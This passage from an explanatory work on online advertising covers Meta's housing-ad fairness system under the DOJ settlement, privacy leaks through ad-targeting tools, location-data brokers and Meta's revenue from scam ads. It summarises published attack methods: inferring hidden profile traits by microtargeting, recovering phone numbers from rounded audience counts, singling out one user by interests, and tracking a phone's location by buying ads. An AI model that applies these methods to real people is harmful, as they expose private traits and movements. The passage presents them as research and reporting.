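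The agreement did not say how much closer. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on targets, or the deal would lapse at the end of the year. After a short extension, they agreed on targets in January 2023, and this kept the settlement in force until 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

VRS compares two fractions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of the impressions of all ads that the advertiser's audience received over the past 30 days, so heavy users count for more. If an audience has 100 men who each saw 10 ads and 100 women who each saw 30, the eligible ratio for men is 0.25, although men are half of the audience. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the housing ad's impressions.

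The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two, ignoring minus signs:

**variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to close the gap. The formula halves the sum because moving an impression changes both groups' shares.

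The calculation uses four groups for race: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta takes a user's sex from their profile and estimates race from their surname and ZIP code. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

Once an ad is running, VRS measures the variance repeatedly and changes the ad's bids to reduce it. A model raises or lowers each bid based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, which leaves out their sex and race. Suppose that in the earlier auction example ad A advertises a job, user 1 is a man and user 2 is a woman. The $5 bid won the auction for the man and lost the one for the woman. VRS could multiply the bid for the woman by slightly more than 3.2, raising it above the $16 needed to win. Or it could cut the bid for the man by more than a fifth, so that the ad lost both auctions. Either change would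 make delivery more equal, but only the first would show the job to the woman.

The agreed targets state what proportion of housing ads must stay within a given variance. They rose in three stages during 2023. The final ones for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) described to the court as the vast majority of housing ads, were:

| Group | Maximum variance | Share of ads that must meet it |
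|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and compared them with the targets. It ran no ads, so it had little means of verifying the totals, and it received no information about what VRS cost advertisers.

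### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of VRS on live ads. Meta turns the system on for any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. Meta's rules require that label on real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things and ran each one with and without the label. Two of the six ads, for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women, were likely to produce a skew. Of the other four, two were for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services.

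Each ad had a $20 budget for 24 hours and targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies in each pair went to separate lists so that they would not bid against each other. They could therefore face different competitors, a problem earlier paired tests had avoided. The researchers partly made up for this by repeating every test on three sets of voters. With six ads tested for both race and sex, this made 36 pairs.

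VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct by sex, since the variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS.

Only Meta knows the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the ads that ran with VRS. This is circular, because those ads will naturally sit close to their own average. But the researchers could also check the estimate against the lists of voters that Facebook had matched to accounts. Facebook had not matched all groups at the same rate, and the matched lists were about 43% Black and 57% white. The average delivery with VRS was 42% Black and 58% white, which is close enough that the estimate is probably sound.

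The improvement raised costs for advertisers. Ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, since a fixed $20 spread over fewer people costs more per person. Landlords get a slightly worse deal, and fewer people looking for a home hear about a given listing.

Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label to test whether VRS worked equally well for these ads.

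| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Under the job and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to most housing ads. These results come from one ad run on three sets of voters, so the size of the gap between the labels is uncertain. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job or credit ads, and had not published separate targets for them. But an employer who read that Meta had extended the system to job ads would have expected lower variance.

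### What the settlement allows

Imana and colleagues also found three ways in which Meta could comply with the settlement without giving more people a fair chance to see an ad. One is to show the ad repeatedly to the same people, because the targets count impressions. If 100 men each see a housing ad once and a single woman sees it 100 times, the ad has zero variance against a 50/50 audience. The researchers would instead count reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

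The settlement also counts every ad above the minimum size equally, which would let Meta meet its targets without adjusting the largest campaigns. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to miss it. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used almost 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures, and assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. At the stricter 5% limit, where 39% of ads may miss the target, the exempt ads could account for 90.3%.

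Nobody has shown that Meta did this. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of ads that met the targets and ads that missed them, and the researchers recommend that a reviewer do so. They also suggest separate targets for small and large campaigns.

The third problem is levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less. The settlement allows the total number of people who see an ad to fall, so cutting the man's bid in the auction example counts as progress. This happened with the hair product ad. In four of its six comparisons, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In another, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number.

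Joachim Baumann and colleagues had warned of this in 2024, when they simulated fairness rules for ad delivery. They found that the rules could make delivery more equal by showing some groups fewer ads, unless the rules also kept the number of impressions from falling. Baumann's 2025 doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the wider problem that some constraints meant to make automated decisions fairer leave certain groups much worse off.

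It is less clear that levelling down is always wrong. If an ad for flats in a white neighbourhood reaches only white people, showing it to fewer of them does nothing for a Black family that still doesn't see it, though it does remove an advantage the white families had no right to. I don't find this very persuasive as a defence of VRS, because the people the law protects are no nearer to getting a home.

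### Splitting the budget

Meta could have met the settlement's goals more cheaply, according to Imana and colleagues. They split $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign using VRS. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

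The method works because each group has its own budget, so the software can't shift money between men and women, or between Black and white users, to get more clicks. An employer can also understand it without knowing how the auction works. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The number of campaigns grows quickly if the advertiser also wants to balance age and language.

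Most advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves. They don't know the race of the people on their customer lists, and Meta bans targeting housing, job and financial ads by gender to prevent exclusion, which also stops advertisers from splitting those budgets by gender. But Meta already estimates race for VRS and offers tools that divide budgets automatically, so it could split the money for them.

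Google lets advertisers target other kinds of ad by gender, but this is difficult when Google doesn't know a user's gender. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised a website for small business owners in Google search results. Women own 39% of American businesses, and the agency wanted equal numbers of men and women to see its ads. Between April and November 2024, Google consistently showed the ads more often to people it had labelled male.

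The simple remedy, separate campaigns for men and women, would have left out people whose gender Google lists as "unknown", because advertisers can't target that category directly. These people are more likely to have little presence online, which is associated with poverty, and some are non-binary. An agency that tried to be fair to women could therefore have ended up hiding public services from people who need them.

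Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included users of unknown gender and ran it in January and February 2025. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting every group separately. They describe it as a middle ground, since ignoring gender is cheaper but leaves the skew in place. Google's gender labels are guesses, and nobody outside Google knows how often they are wrong, so a campaign that looks balanced in Google's reports may be less balanced in reality.

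In California, ads for a food benefit reached too few Spanish speakers, which could widen the gap in who claims it. Discrimination law doesn't cover ads for public services in the way it covers ads for housing or jobs, so agencies have to check for skew on their own initiative.

### After June 2026

The court's authority over Meta, the four-monthly reports and the reviewer's checks were all due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, and Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it still uses VRS. The settlement doesn't require Meta to keep using VRS after that date.

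The limits on advertisers that Meta accepted in 2019 still seem to be in place. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, lists them for housing, job and financial ads. Advertisers can't use lookalike audiences for these ads either, and in America they must include everybody within at least 15 miles of a chosen place. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, found Meta's help page on these categories still up at the end of August. But neither page mentions VRS, and a company can keep all these limits while its delivery system skews who sees the ads, as Meta's did in 2019.

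Outsiders can check for themselves whether Meta has turned the system off. The 2025 test needed only an ordinary advertising account and $1,440 for 36 pairs of $20 ads. If someone reran the hair product ad and the housing label no longer changed who saw it, that would be strong evidence that Meta had turned the system off.

The Justice Department could also sue again. It promised not to bring a related case while the settlement lasted, and it permanently gave up the claims it had when the settlement began in June 2022. It therefore seems free to sue over anything Meta has done since then, though it would have to prove discrimination in court, which it did not have to do to get the settlement.

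The targets that lapsed covered only housing ads shown in the United States, so they never protected people in Europe. Meta applies similar limits on targeting to job ads in Europe, but the job ads that Ali and colleagues ran had no targeting by sex or race, and different ads still reached very different groups of people.

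## How do advertising systems expose personal data to outsiders?

Facebook gives advertisers statistics about the audiences they choose, but never a list of the people who saw an ad. Its executives used to assure users that advertisers received no personal information about them. But in 2010 Aleksandra Korolova, who later helped to measure skewed ad delivery, realised that an advertiser who targeted a single person could use those statistics to learn facts about that person.

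Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, describes a test on a friend who had hidden her date of birth from everybody on Facebook. The friend was the only person at her workplace who had gone to a particular college, so an ad aimed at women with that employer and that college could reach nobody else. Korolova ran five copies of one ad, each aimed at a different age from 33 to 37. Only the copy for 35-year-olds received any impressions, which correctly revealed the friend's age. The test cost a few cents, and the friend did not have to click on anything. Korolova used the same method to learn that a woman who was not her Facebook friend was interested in women, which the woman had shared only with her friends.

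The method worked because Facebook used hidden profile information to decide who matched an ad, so showing the ad revealed that information. Korolova also described a method that relies on clicks. If an advertiser aims an ad for marriage counselling at one colleague and the colleague clicks on it, the advertiser learns something the colleague never posted. She tested this only with harmless subjects, such as whether a particular person was hiring.

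Korolova reported the problem to Facebook on 13 July 2010. Facebook already showed advertisers an estimate of how many people an ad could reach. A week after her report, it began to check that estimate when an advertiser created an ad, and to suggest a broader audience if the estimate was about 20 or fewer. Korolova wrote that a determined attacker could use fake accounts to get above that number. She preferred that Facebook match ads only against information that users had made visible to everyone, so that a match would tell an attacker nothing that the public profile didn't already show. But many users share most of their information only with friends, so this would have made Facebook's targeting less precise and less valuable to advertisers. She knew of no complete way to prevent attackers from inferring personal information from clicks.

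The leak came from combining targeting, hidden profile fields and daily statistics, each of which worked as Facebook had designed it.

### Phone numbers from a rounded total

Customer lists opened another leak of the same kind. Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks with Facebook’s PII-based Targeting* (2018), showed that an outsider who knew only somebody's email address could use Facebook's ad tools to find their phone number. (PII is personally identifying information, such as an email address.)

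Facebook told advertisers how many people it had matched to their lists, rounding the number so that nobody could tell from the total whether a particular person was included. But it always rounded in the same way. If it reported 29 matches as 20 and 30 matches as 30, an attacker with a list with exactly 29 matches could add one more email address and see whether the total rose to 30, which would show that the new address had also matched.

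Facebook also counted each person once, even if the list contained both their email address and their phone number. So if the attacker added an email address to a list of phone numbers and the total did not change, the owner of that address was already on the list under a phone number. Weis (2019), a former Facebook employee who was involved in the company's response, explains in the talk *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising* that each comparison tested whether a given digit was in a given position, so 7 × 10 = 70 comparisons were enough to identify a seven-digit local number.

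The attack did not require running an ad or spending money, and the victim could not detect it. A website that used Facebook's tracking code could also have found its visitors' phone numbers.

Facebook rounded audience sizes to protect privacy and counted each person once to give advertisers an accurate total. Venkatadri and colleagues proposed that Facebook count an email address and a phone number separately, even if they belonged to the same person, so that audience sizes would not reveal the connection. Weis says that Facebook could not accept this because it would have inflated the audience sizes shown to advertisers. Facebook had already been in trouble for overstating video audiences, and might have been sued.

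Facebook stopped showing sizes for audiences that mixed different kinds of contact details. Even this narrow change led hundreds of customers to ask why their estimates had disappeared, according to Weis. Weis also says the usual defences would not have worked, because honest advertisers upload so many odd lists that an attacker's would not stand out, and an attacker could get around a limit on queries by using several accounts. Facebook could have reserved the feature for companies that spend a lot, but it was especially useful to small businesses.

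In March 2018 the same research team reported that the estimates could also reveal attributes of the people on a list, and Facebook withdrew reach estimates from every campaign that used customer lists, according to MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences*. Facebook restored the estimates more than a year later, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Reinstating Reach Estimates In Custom Audiences*. Weis did not know what protections Facebook had added, but he said the researchers had since seen small distortions in the estimates, which suggests that Facebook was adding random noise.

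Facebook matched customer lists against phone numbers that included some users had provided only to secure their accounts with login codes sent by text message. In a letter from the campaign group Privacy International, Napolitano (2019) quotes Facebook as saying that it no longer uses newly added numbers of this kind to match customer lists or deliver ads. The quoted statement does not mention numbers added earlier.

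### Ads that only one person sees

Faizullabhoy and Korolova, in *Facebook’s Advertising Platform* (2018), reported three more weaknesses, and Facebook treated each one differently.

Facebook's Audience Insights tool described an advertiser's audience in more than 2,000 categories, even when the customer list contained only one person. With their friends' consent, researchers used it to look up the friends' income, home value, relationship status and interest in hunting. Facebook had inferred some of these details, which the friends had never provided. Facebook asked for video proof within four days, limited the tool to lists of at least 20 people and paid a $2,000 reward.

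Faizullabhoy and Korolova could also show an ad to one chosen person by filling the rest of a 20-person list, Facebook's minimum, with accounts that would never see it, such as those of people who block ads. Facebook took two months to answer substantively, and said the feature was "working as designed". At the time, Google required 1,000 people on a customer list, Twitter 500 and LinkedIn 300. Facebook had raised its minimum to 100 by 2021.

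Researchers aimed Facebook ads at an area only a few hundred feet wide. Facebook's smallest target area was a circle with a one-mile radius, but advertisers could exclude other circles from it. An advertiser could therefore target visitors to a single abortion clinic or cancer centre. The researchers reported this to Facebook, which closed the report without fixing anything.

Faizullabhoy and Korolova blame Facebook's haphazard approach to privacy, since different teams presumably built the tools and nobody systematically checked how they worked together. Facebook also allowed outside researchers to run tests only on test accounts, which contain no private data, so a researcher who obeyed the rules could not have found the leak in Audience Insights.

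An advertiser can reach one person without any contact details, as González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, demonstrated. They started with the interests that Facebook had assigned to 2,390 people who had installed the team's browser extension. They then asked Facebook's ad tool how many users shared combinations of between one and 25 of these interests. When they collected the data, in 2017, Facebook reported no audience smaller than 20, so the researchers fitted a curve to the falling sizes and extended it:

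**log(audience size) = B − A × log(N + 1)**

To have a 90% chance of singling out one person among 1.5 billion users, an advertiser would need an estimated 22 interests picked at random from that person's list, or only the four rarest. The estimates come from a curve in which the audience shrinks to one person when N = 10^(B/A) − 1, where N is the number of interests and A and B are constants fitted to the data.

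The sample was mostly male and self-selected, and the curve extends to audience sizes that nobody could observe, so the researchers tested the result on themselves. They ran 21 campaigns aimed at three members of the team. Nine campaigns reached only the intended person, including eight of the nine that used 18 or more interests. No campaign with nine or fewer interests succeeded. The successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total because each ad reached only one person. The others cost up to €31 each because they showed the ad to thousands of strangers.

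Facebook should have blocked these campaigns if it still enforced the minimum audience of about 20 people that it had introduced in response to Korolova's attack. It warned the team once that an audience was too narrow, but the warning disappeared when they swapped one interest for another. Facebook closed the team's account a few days after the experiment without saying why. The researchers recommended requiring every campaign to target at least 1,000 active users and use fewer than nine interests. An advertising company told them that less than 1% of campaigns use more than nine.

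An attacker would still have to know a person's Facebook interests, which are not public, but the equivalent information on LinkedIn is visible to every member. *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII* (Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a person's location and 13 random skills from their profile had a 75% chance of identifying them uniquely among some 970 million users. In the researchers' tests, every ad that used at least 13 skills reached only the intended person. LinkedIn's guidelines set a minimum audience of 300, but because of a bug, its software did not enforce it. The researchers reported the problem in April 2023, and LinkedIn replied that it was not a vulnerability and closed the case. By November the method no longer worked.

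An ad targeted at one person can also deceive that person. According to a Sunday Times story cited by González-Cabañas and colleagues, Jeremy Corbyn, who led Britain's Labour Party in the 2017 election, wanted to spend heavily on ads urging people to register to vote. His campaign chiefs disagreed and instead spent £5,000 on ads that only Corbyn, his associates and a few friendly journalists would see, so he believed the campaign he wanted was under way.

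Advertisers can still learn private information about users when a platform shows them who reacted to or commented on an ad. Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, simulated an advertiser who runs many targeted campaigns and records which users respond to each. After 160 campaigns, given one person with a private trait, such as a health interest, and one without it, the advertiser could tell which was which about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That is weak evidence about any one person, though it could be useful to somebody sorting through thousands. The users were synthetic, so the simulation doesn't show that anybody has done this. The signal disappeared when the advertiser received only totals.

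### Cambridge Analytica and the data of friends

Cambridge Analytica wanted data for political ads, but it got the data through Facebook's app platform, not its advertising system. From about 2010, Facebook let outside developers build apps that could ask users for permission to read their profiles. An app could also ask to read what a user's friends had shared with that user, such as birthdays and liked pages. This let developers make social apps, like a calendar of friends' birthdays, but it also let one person hand over the data of hundreds of friends who never saw the request.

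Facebook used to let apps collect data about their users' friends. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this permission for a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. By comparing their quiz answers with the pages they had liked, Kogan estimated which likes went with which personality traits, then predicted the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz. He passed the results to Cambridge Analytica's parent company. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data about up to 87 million people, or roughly 320 for every person who installed it, but Cambridge Analytica said that it had licensed data on no more than 30 million.

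Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data. The change applied to new apps immediately, but existing ones, including Kogan's, had another year. In 2018 Facebook told Congress that it had given 61 companies even longer.

The app's access to friends' data was therefore by design, but passing the data on broke Facebook's rules, which prohibited developers from selling it or giving it to others. Facebook could not enforce that rule on data already on somebody else's computer. After The Guardian revealed the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. It did not tell the people affected until April 2018, weeks after a whistleblower had made the story front-page news. The FTC imposed a new privacy order on the company in 2019.

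It is much less clear that the data changed any votes. Kogan told the US Senate that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's personality traits wrong as to get them all right, and that using them could only hurt a campaign. He had an obvious reason to play the data down, just as Cambridge Analytica had one to exaggerate its value when seeking clients.

The best independent evidence on whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked comes from the UK Information Commissioner, whose staff examined the firm's seized computers. In October 2020 she told Parliament that the firm used mostly well-known techniques, that some of its own staff had doubted the accuracy of its work, and that it had played no significant part in the Brexit referendum. Ted Cruz's presidential campaign used the firm's personality profiles, while Trump's campaign said it had relied on the Republican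 Party's voter data instead. Measuring the targeting's effect would require comparing similar voters with and without it, and nobody has published such a comparison. The loss of privacy is the harm that can be established, and it occurred whether or not the predictions worked.

### Tracking people by buying ads

In real-time bidding, a request for an ad can include a phone's coordinates and advertising ID, and nobody can be sure which recipients keep them. Facebook, by contrast, knew which app had taken its users' data.

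Someone can also track a person by buying ads, without receiving these requests. In 2017 Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington tested what an ordinary advertiser could learn by targeting ads at one phone whose advertising ID they knew. Each ad would appear only in a particular small area, so the advertiser's report of which ads the phone had displayed showed where it had been. This located a person to within 8 metres, according to the University of Washington's *Security Lab researchers uncover how online advertising can be used to track* (2017). A grid of such ads revealed the person's daily routine. The target did not have to click on an ad, but did have to use an app that displayed it.

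The researchers had a budget of about $1,000, according to DataEthics.eu. They could count how many people in a particular house used Grindr, a gay dating app, or a Quran app. Vines said that anyone from "a foreign intelligence agent to a jealous spouse" could do this. An article carried by the news aggregator MacSurfer noted that the team had used advertising tracking features for another purpose, without exploiting "a bug or loophole".

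Apple has since made this harder by letting iPhone apps read the advertising ID only if the user agrees to tracking.

### How location data reaches brokers

Data brokers collect the same information about millions of people at once. Some take part in ad auctions and keep the data they receive, as the FTC alleged Mobilewalla did. Others pay app developers to include their code in apps, or buy data from other brokers.

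In 2022 the FTC also sued Kochava, alleging that the broker sold data that could trace people to abortion clinics and places of worship. In February 2024 a federal judge allowed an amended complaint to proceed. In January 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with X-Mode Social, which had gathered location data through code in other companies' apps. The order prohibited X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about sensitive places. That December the FTC reached a similar settlement with Gravy Analytics, which claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. That order makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

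A few weeks later, hackers published a sample of Gravy's data. The sample listed thousands of apps as sources, but several of the apps' makers said they had never dealt with Gravy. This would make sense if the data came from ad auctions, because an app's owner does not choose which companies receive the bid request.

A stranger could usually identify the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another, even though the data rarely includes names and brokers often call it anonymous. Research cited by González-Cabañas and colleagues found that the time and place of four phone calls were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

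In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained a free sample of location data from an American data broker. It contained 3.6 billion location points from up to 11 million phones in Germany over about two months. The reporters followed phones between private homes and military or intelligence sites, and identified some of the owners.

The Belgian newspaper L'Echo then obtained a free sample covering only two weeks of 2025, and its reporter Nicolas Baudoux used it to find out where a colleague had been. "Even with that we could identify people," he says in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026). A reporter's movements can reveal their sources. Both brokers gave Europeans' locations to strangers who asked for a sample, despite strict data protection law.

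### Who buys it

Private groups have used the data against individuals. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter in the United States used records from Grindr to trace a senior official of the bishops' conference to gay bars, and he resigned. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a group in Colorado had spent millions of dollars on app data, some of it from ad exchanges, to identify priests who used gay dating apps.

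Governments also buy location data from the ad industry. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. Federal agencies took the view that the ruling did not cover data that anybody could buy. This loophole lets them get, without asking a judge, the kind of record that the court meant to protect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security was buying location data for immigration enforcement from Venntel, a subsidiary of Gravy. In *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location*, Cohen and Hongo (2026) say that Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, has used location data from the ad industry. Privacy International's *Mobile App Monetisation* warns that police and military forces may buy data that apps collect.

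The FTC acts against data brokers one company at a time, under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Phone companies have a specific legal duty to protect their customers' location data, but an ad exchange that handles the same phone's location does not. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, which had fined AT&T and Verizon for selling access to such data, according to Techdirt's *location data* coverage.

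The technical fix is fairly simple. If every exchange removed identifiers and blurred coordinates for everyone, as Index Exchange does for Americans who opt out, brokers could no longer use these requests to follow a phone from one day to the next. But requests with more personal data attract higher bids, so an exchange that did this alone would probably lose business to the others.

Much of the data also gets into the system without a deliberate decision by the app's developer. Many developers earn money by adding an advertising company's software kit to their apps. In August 2026, Cohen and Budington (2026), in *Developers*, identified several kits that collect and share users' location by default once the app has permission to use it. The companies disclose this in their public documentation, so the behavior is intended, but a developer who overlooks the setting may not know it is on.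 EFF (2026), which published the investigation, says the kits feed locations into the systems that brokers use to track people. Someone who shares their location with a weather app to get a local forecast has no practical way of knowing whether its developer changed the setting.

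## How do scammers benefit from personalised advertising?

Scammers can profit from personal data without holding any themselves. Anyone who buys an ad on Facebook or Instagram benefits from Meta's predictions about who will respond, so the same system that shows ads for running shoes to runners shows ads for fake investments to people who might fall for them.

### How one click leads to more scam ads

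Meta's software infers people's interests partly from their clicks, including clicks on fraudulent ads. If a retired man clicks on an ad in which a famous investor appears to recommend a trading club, the software raises its estimate of how likely he is to act on similar ads, and raises it again if he clicks again. The auction multiplies that estimate by the advertiser's bid, so he starts to see ads for fake trading clubs that would previously have lost the auction.

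Meta's staff knew about this effect. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters published stories based on four years of internal Meta documents, which later won a Pulitzer Prize for the reporting. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system delivers ads based on a user's interests. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Reuters did choose what to quote, but the ad auction produces this effect whatever else the documents contain.

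The loop saves the scammer the work of finding victims, and Meta also helps with the wording. In November 2025 Horwitz ran ads for an invented crypto business, asking people whether they wanted a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software suggested ten variants, some with new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to test them and spend his money on the ones that performed best. Horwitz declined. His own versions still reached more than 20,000 people, and over three dozen got in touch, including a man who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told them all that he was a reporter. A real scammer would have had no reason to decline the test, which would have found the wording that drew in the most people.

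### How much Meta earns from scam ads

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, including medical products. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later found that the true number was lower, but he would not give it. Meta also told the technology newsletter Platformer that fraud brought in less than 10% of revenue, but did not give another figure (*Meta has a scam problem*).

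A narrower estimate covers only "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud. Meta's staff calculated in December 2024 that its platforms showed users 15 billion of these ads a day. Another document from around that time put Meta's annual revenue from them at about $7 billion, or 4% of its total.

Together, the two figures imply that Meta earned roughly $1.28 per thousand impressions of high-risk scam ads. At that price, a scammer who takes $1,000 from one victim can buy about 780,000 more impressions. Both figures are rough internal estimates, but even if the true price were several times higher, a scam could pay for itself with very few victims.

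### Why likely fraudsters keep their accounts

Meta's software calculates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%.

For example, if the software estimated that each of 100 advertisers was 80% likely to be a fraudster, Meta would ban none of them, because none would reach the 95% threshold. If those estimates were accurate, about 80 fraudsters would go on advertising. Banning all 100 advertisers would stop them but would also shut out about 20 honest businesses.

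Whether that would be worth it depends on how the two kinds of mistake compare. Let F be the harm a fraudster does if Meta leaves the account open, and H the harm of banning an honest advertiser. If the chance of fraud is p, a ban does more good than harm when:

**p × F > (1 − p) × H**

At p = 0.95 the two sides are equal when H is 19 times F, so a 95% threshold makes sense only if one wrongful ban does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. At an 80% threshold, the ratio would be 4 to 1. A wrongful ban can badly hurt a small shop, as the losses after Apple's tracking change suggest, but 19 to 1 is hard to defend when one fraudster can take somebody's savings. Meta also has options short of a ban, such as requiring all 100 advertisers to prove their identity before they advertise again. That would take the honest ones some time and put many of the fraudsters out of business.

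Meta was lenient in other ways too. According to one 2024 document, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while other documents state that some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at companies that the advertisers pretended to represent.

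Meta says its enforcement is working. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. The fall may be real, but reports are a weak measure of scam ads because people who get no response may stop sending them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Those reports concerned messages, so they don't show how Meta handled reports about ads, but Platformer cites them as a reason to be cautious about the decline.

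### Charging suspects more

Meta charges advertisers more if it suspects them of fraud but is not certain enough to ban them. The documents call this a "penalty bid" and describe it as a centrepiece of Meta's efforts to reduce scams in 2024.

Reuters does not explain how Meta calculates the penalty. One simple way would be to count only half of the suspect's bid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suspected scammer bids $30 against the meal-kit ad that scored 0.18 in the earlier auction example, and that both ads have a quality score of 0.02.

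| User | Estimated action rate for the scam ad | Scam ad's score without penalty | Scam ad's score with bid halved | Winner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has never clicked on a scam ad | 1% | 0.32 | 0.17 | Meal kit |
| Has clicked on several | 3% | 0.92 | 0.47 | Scam |

Without the penalty, the scam ad would reach both users. The penalty keeps it from reaching the first, who was unlikely to respond, but the ad still easily wins the second, whose earlier clicks have raised the estimate. So the penalty can reduce the number of scam ads while protecting the most susceptible people least.

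The scammer could also cancel the penalty by bidding $60. If one click in 50 leads to a victim who loses $5,000, each click is worth $100 on average, so the higher bid still leaves a profit. Most honest advertisers can't bid that much, because they have to pay to supply a product.

Some suspected scammers can afford to pay higher advertising rates. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers worldwide. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with Tengze. Reuters reporters who visited Tengze's registered address found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing.

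Penalty bids reduce the number of scam ads Meta sells but raise the price of the rest, which offsets part of the lost revenue. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, Meta did not profit from the scheme as a whole, though it probably lost less revenue than it would have by banning the same advertisers.

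### A limit on lost revenue

A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. The limit included revenue lost by blocking honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," so they probably treated the figure as a hard limit.

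By comparison, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a "higher legal risk", about 26 times the limit. The team could do more than this gap suggests, because when Meta removes a scam ad, the runner-up in the auction takes the space, and Meta loses only the difference between what the two advertisers would pay.

Meta planned to slowly cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, but according to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators over scam ads. The document also states that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone said that was not company policy.

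### What happened when Meta tried harder

The best evidence that Meta could have removed many more of these ads comes from China. The government there blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad, and in 2024 they spent more than $18 billion doing so. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money went to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to reduce these ads, and in the second half of the year the share fell to 9%.

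Then Meta disbanded the team. According to a late 2024 document, the company had asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads accounted for about 16% of its revenue from China.

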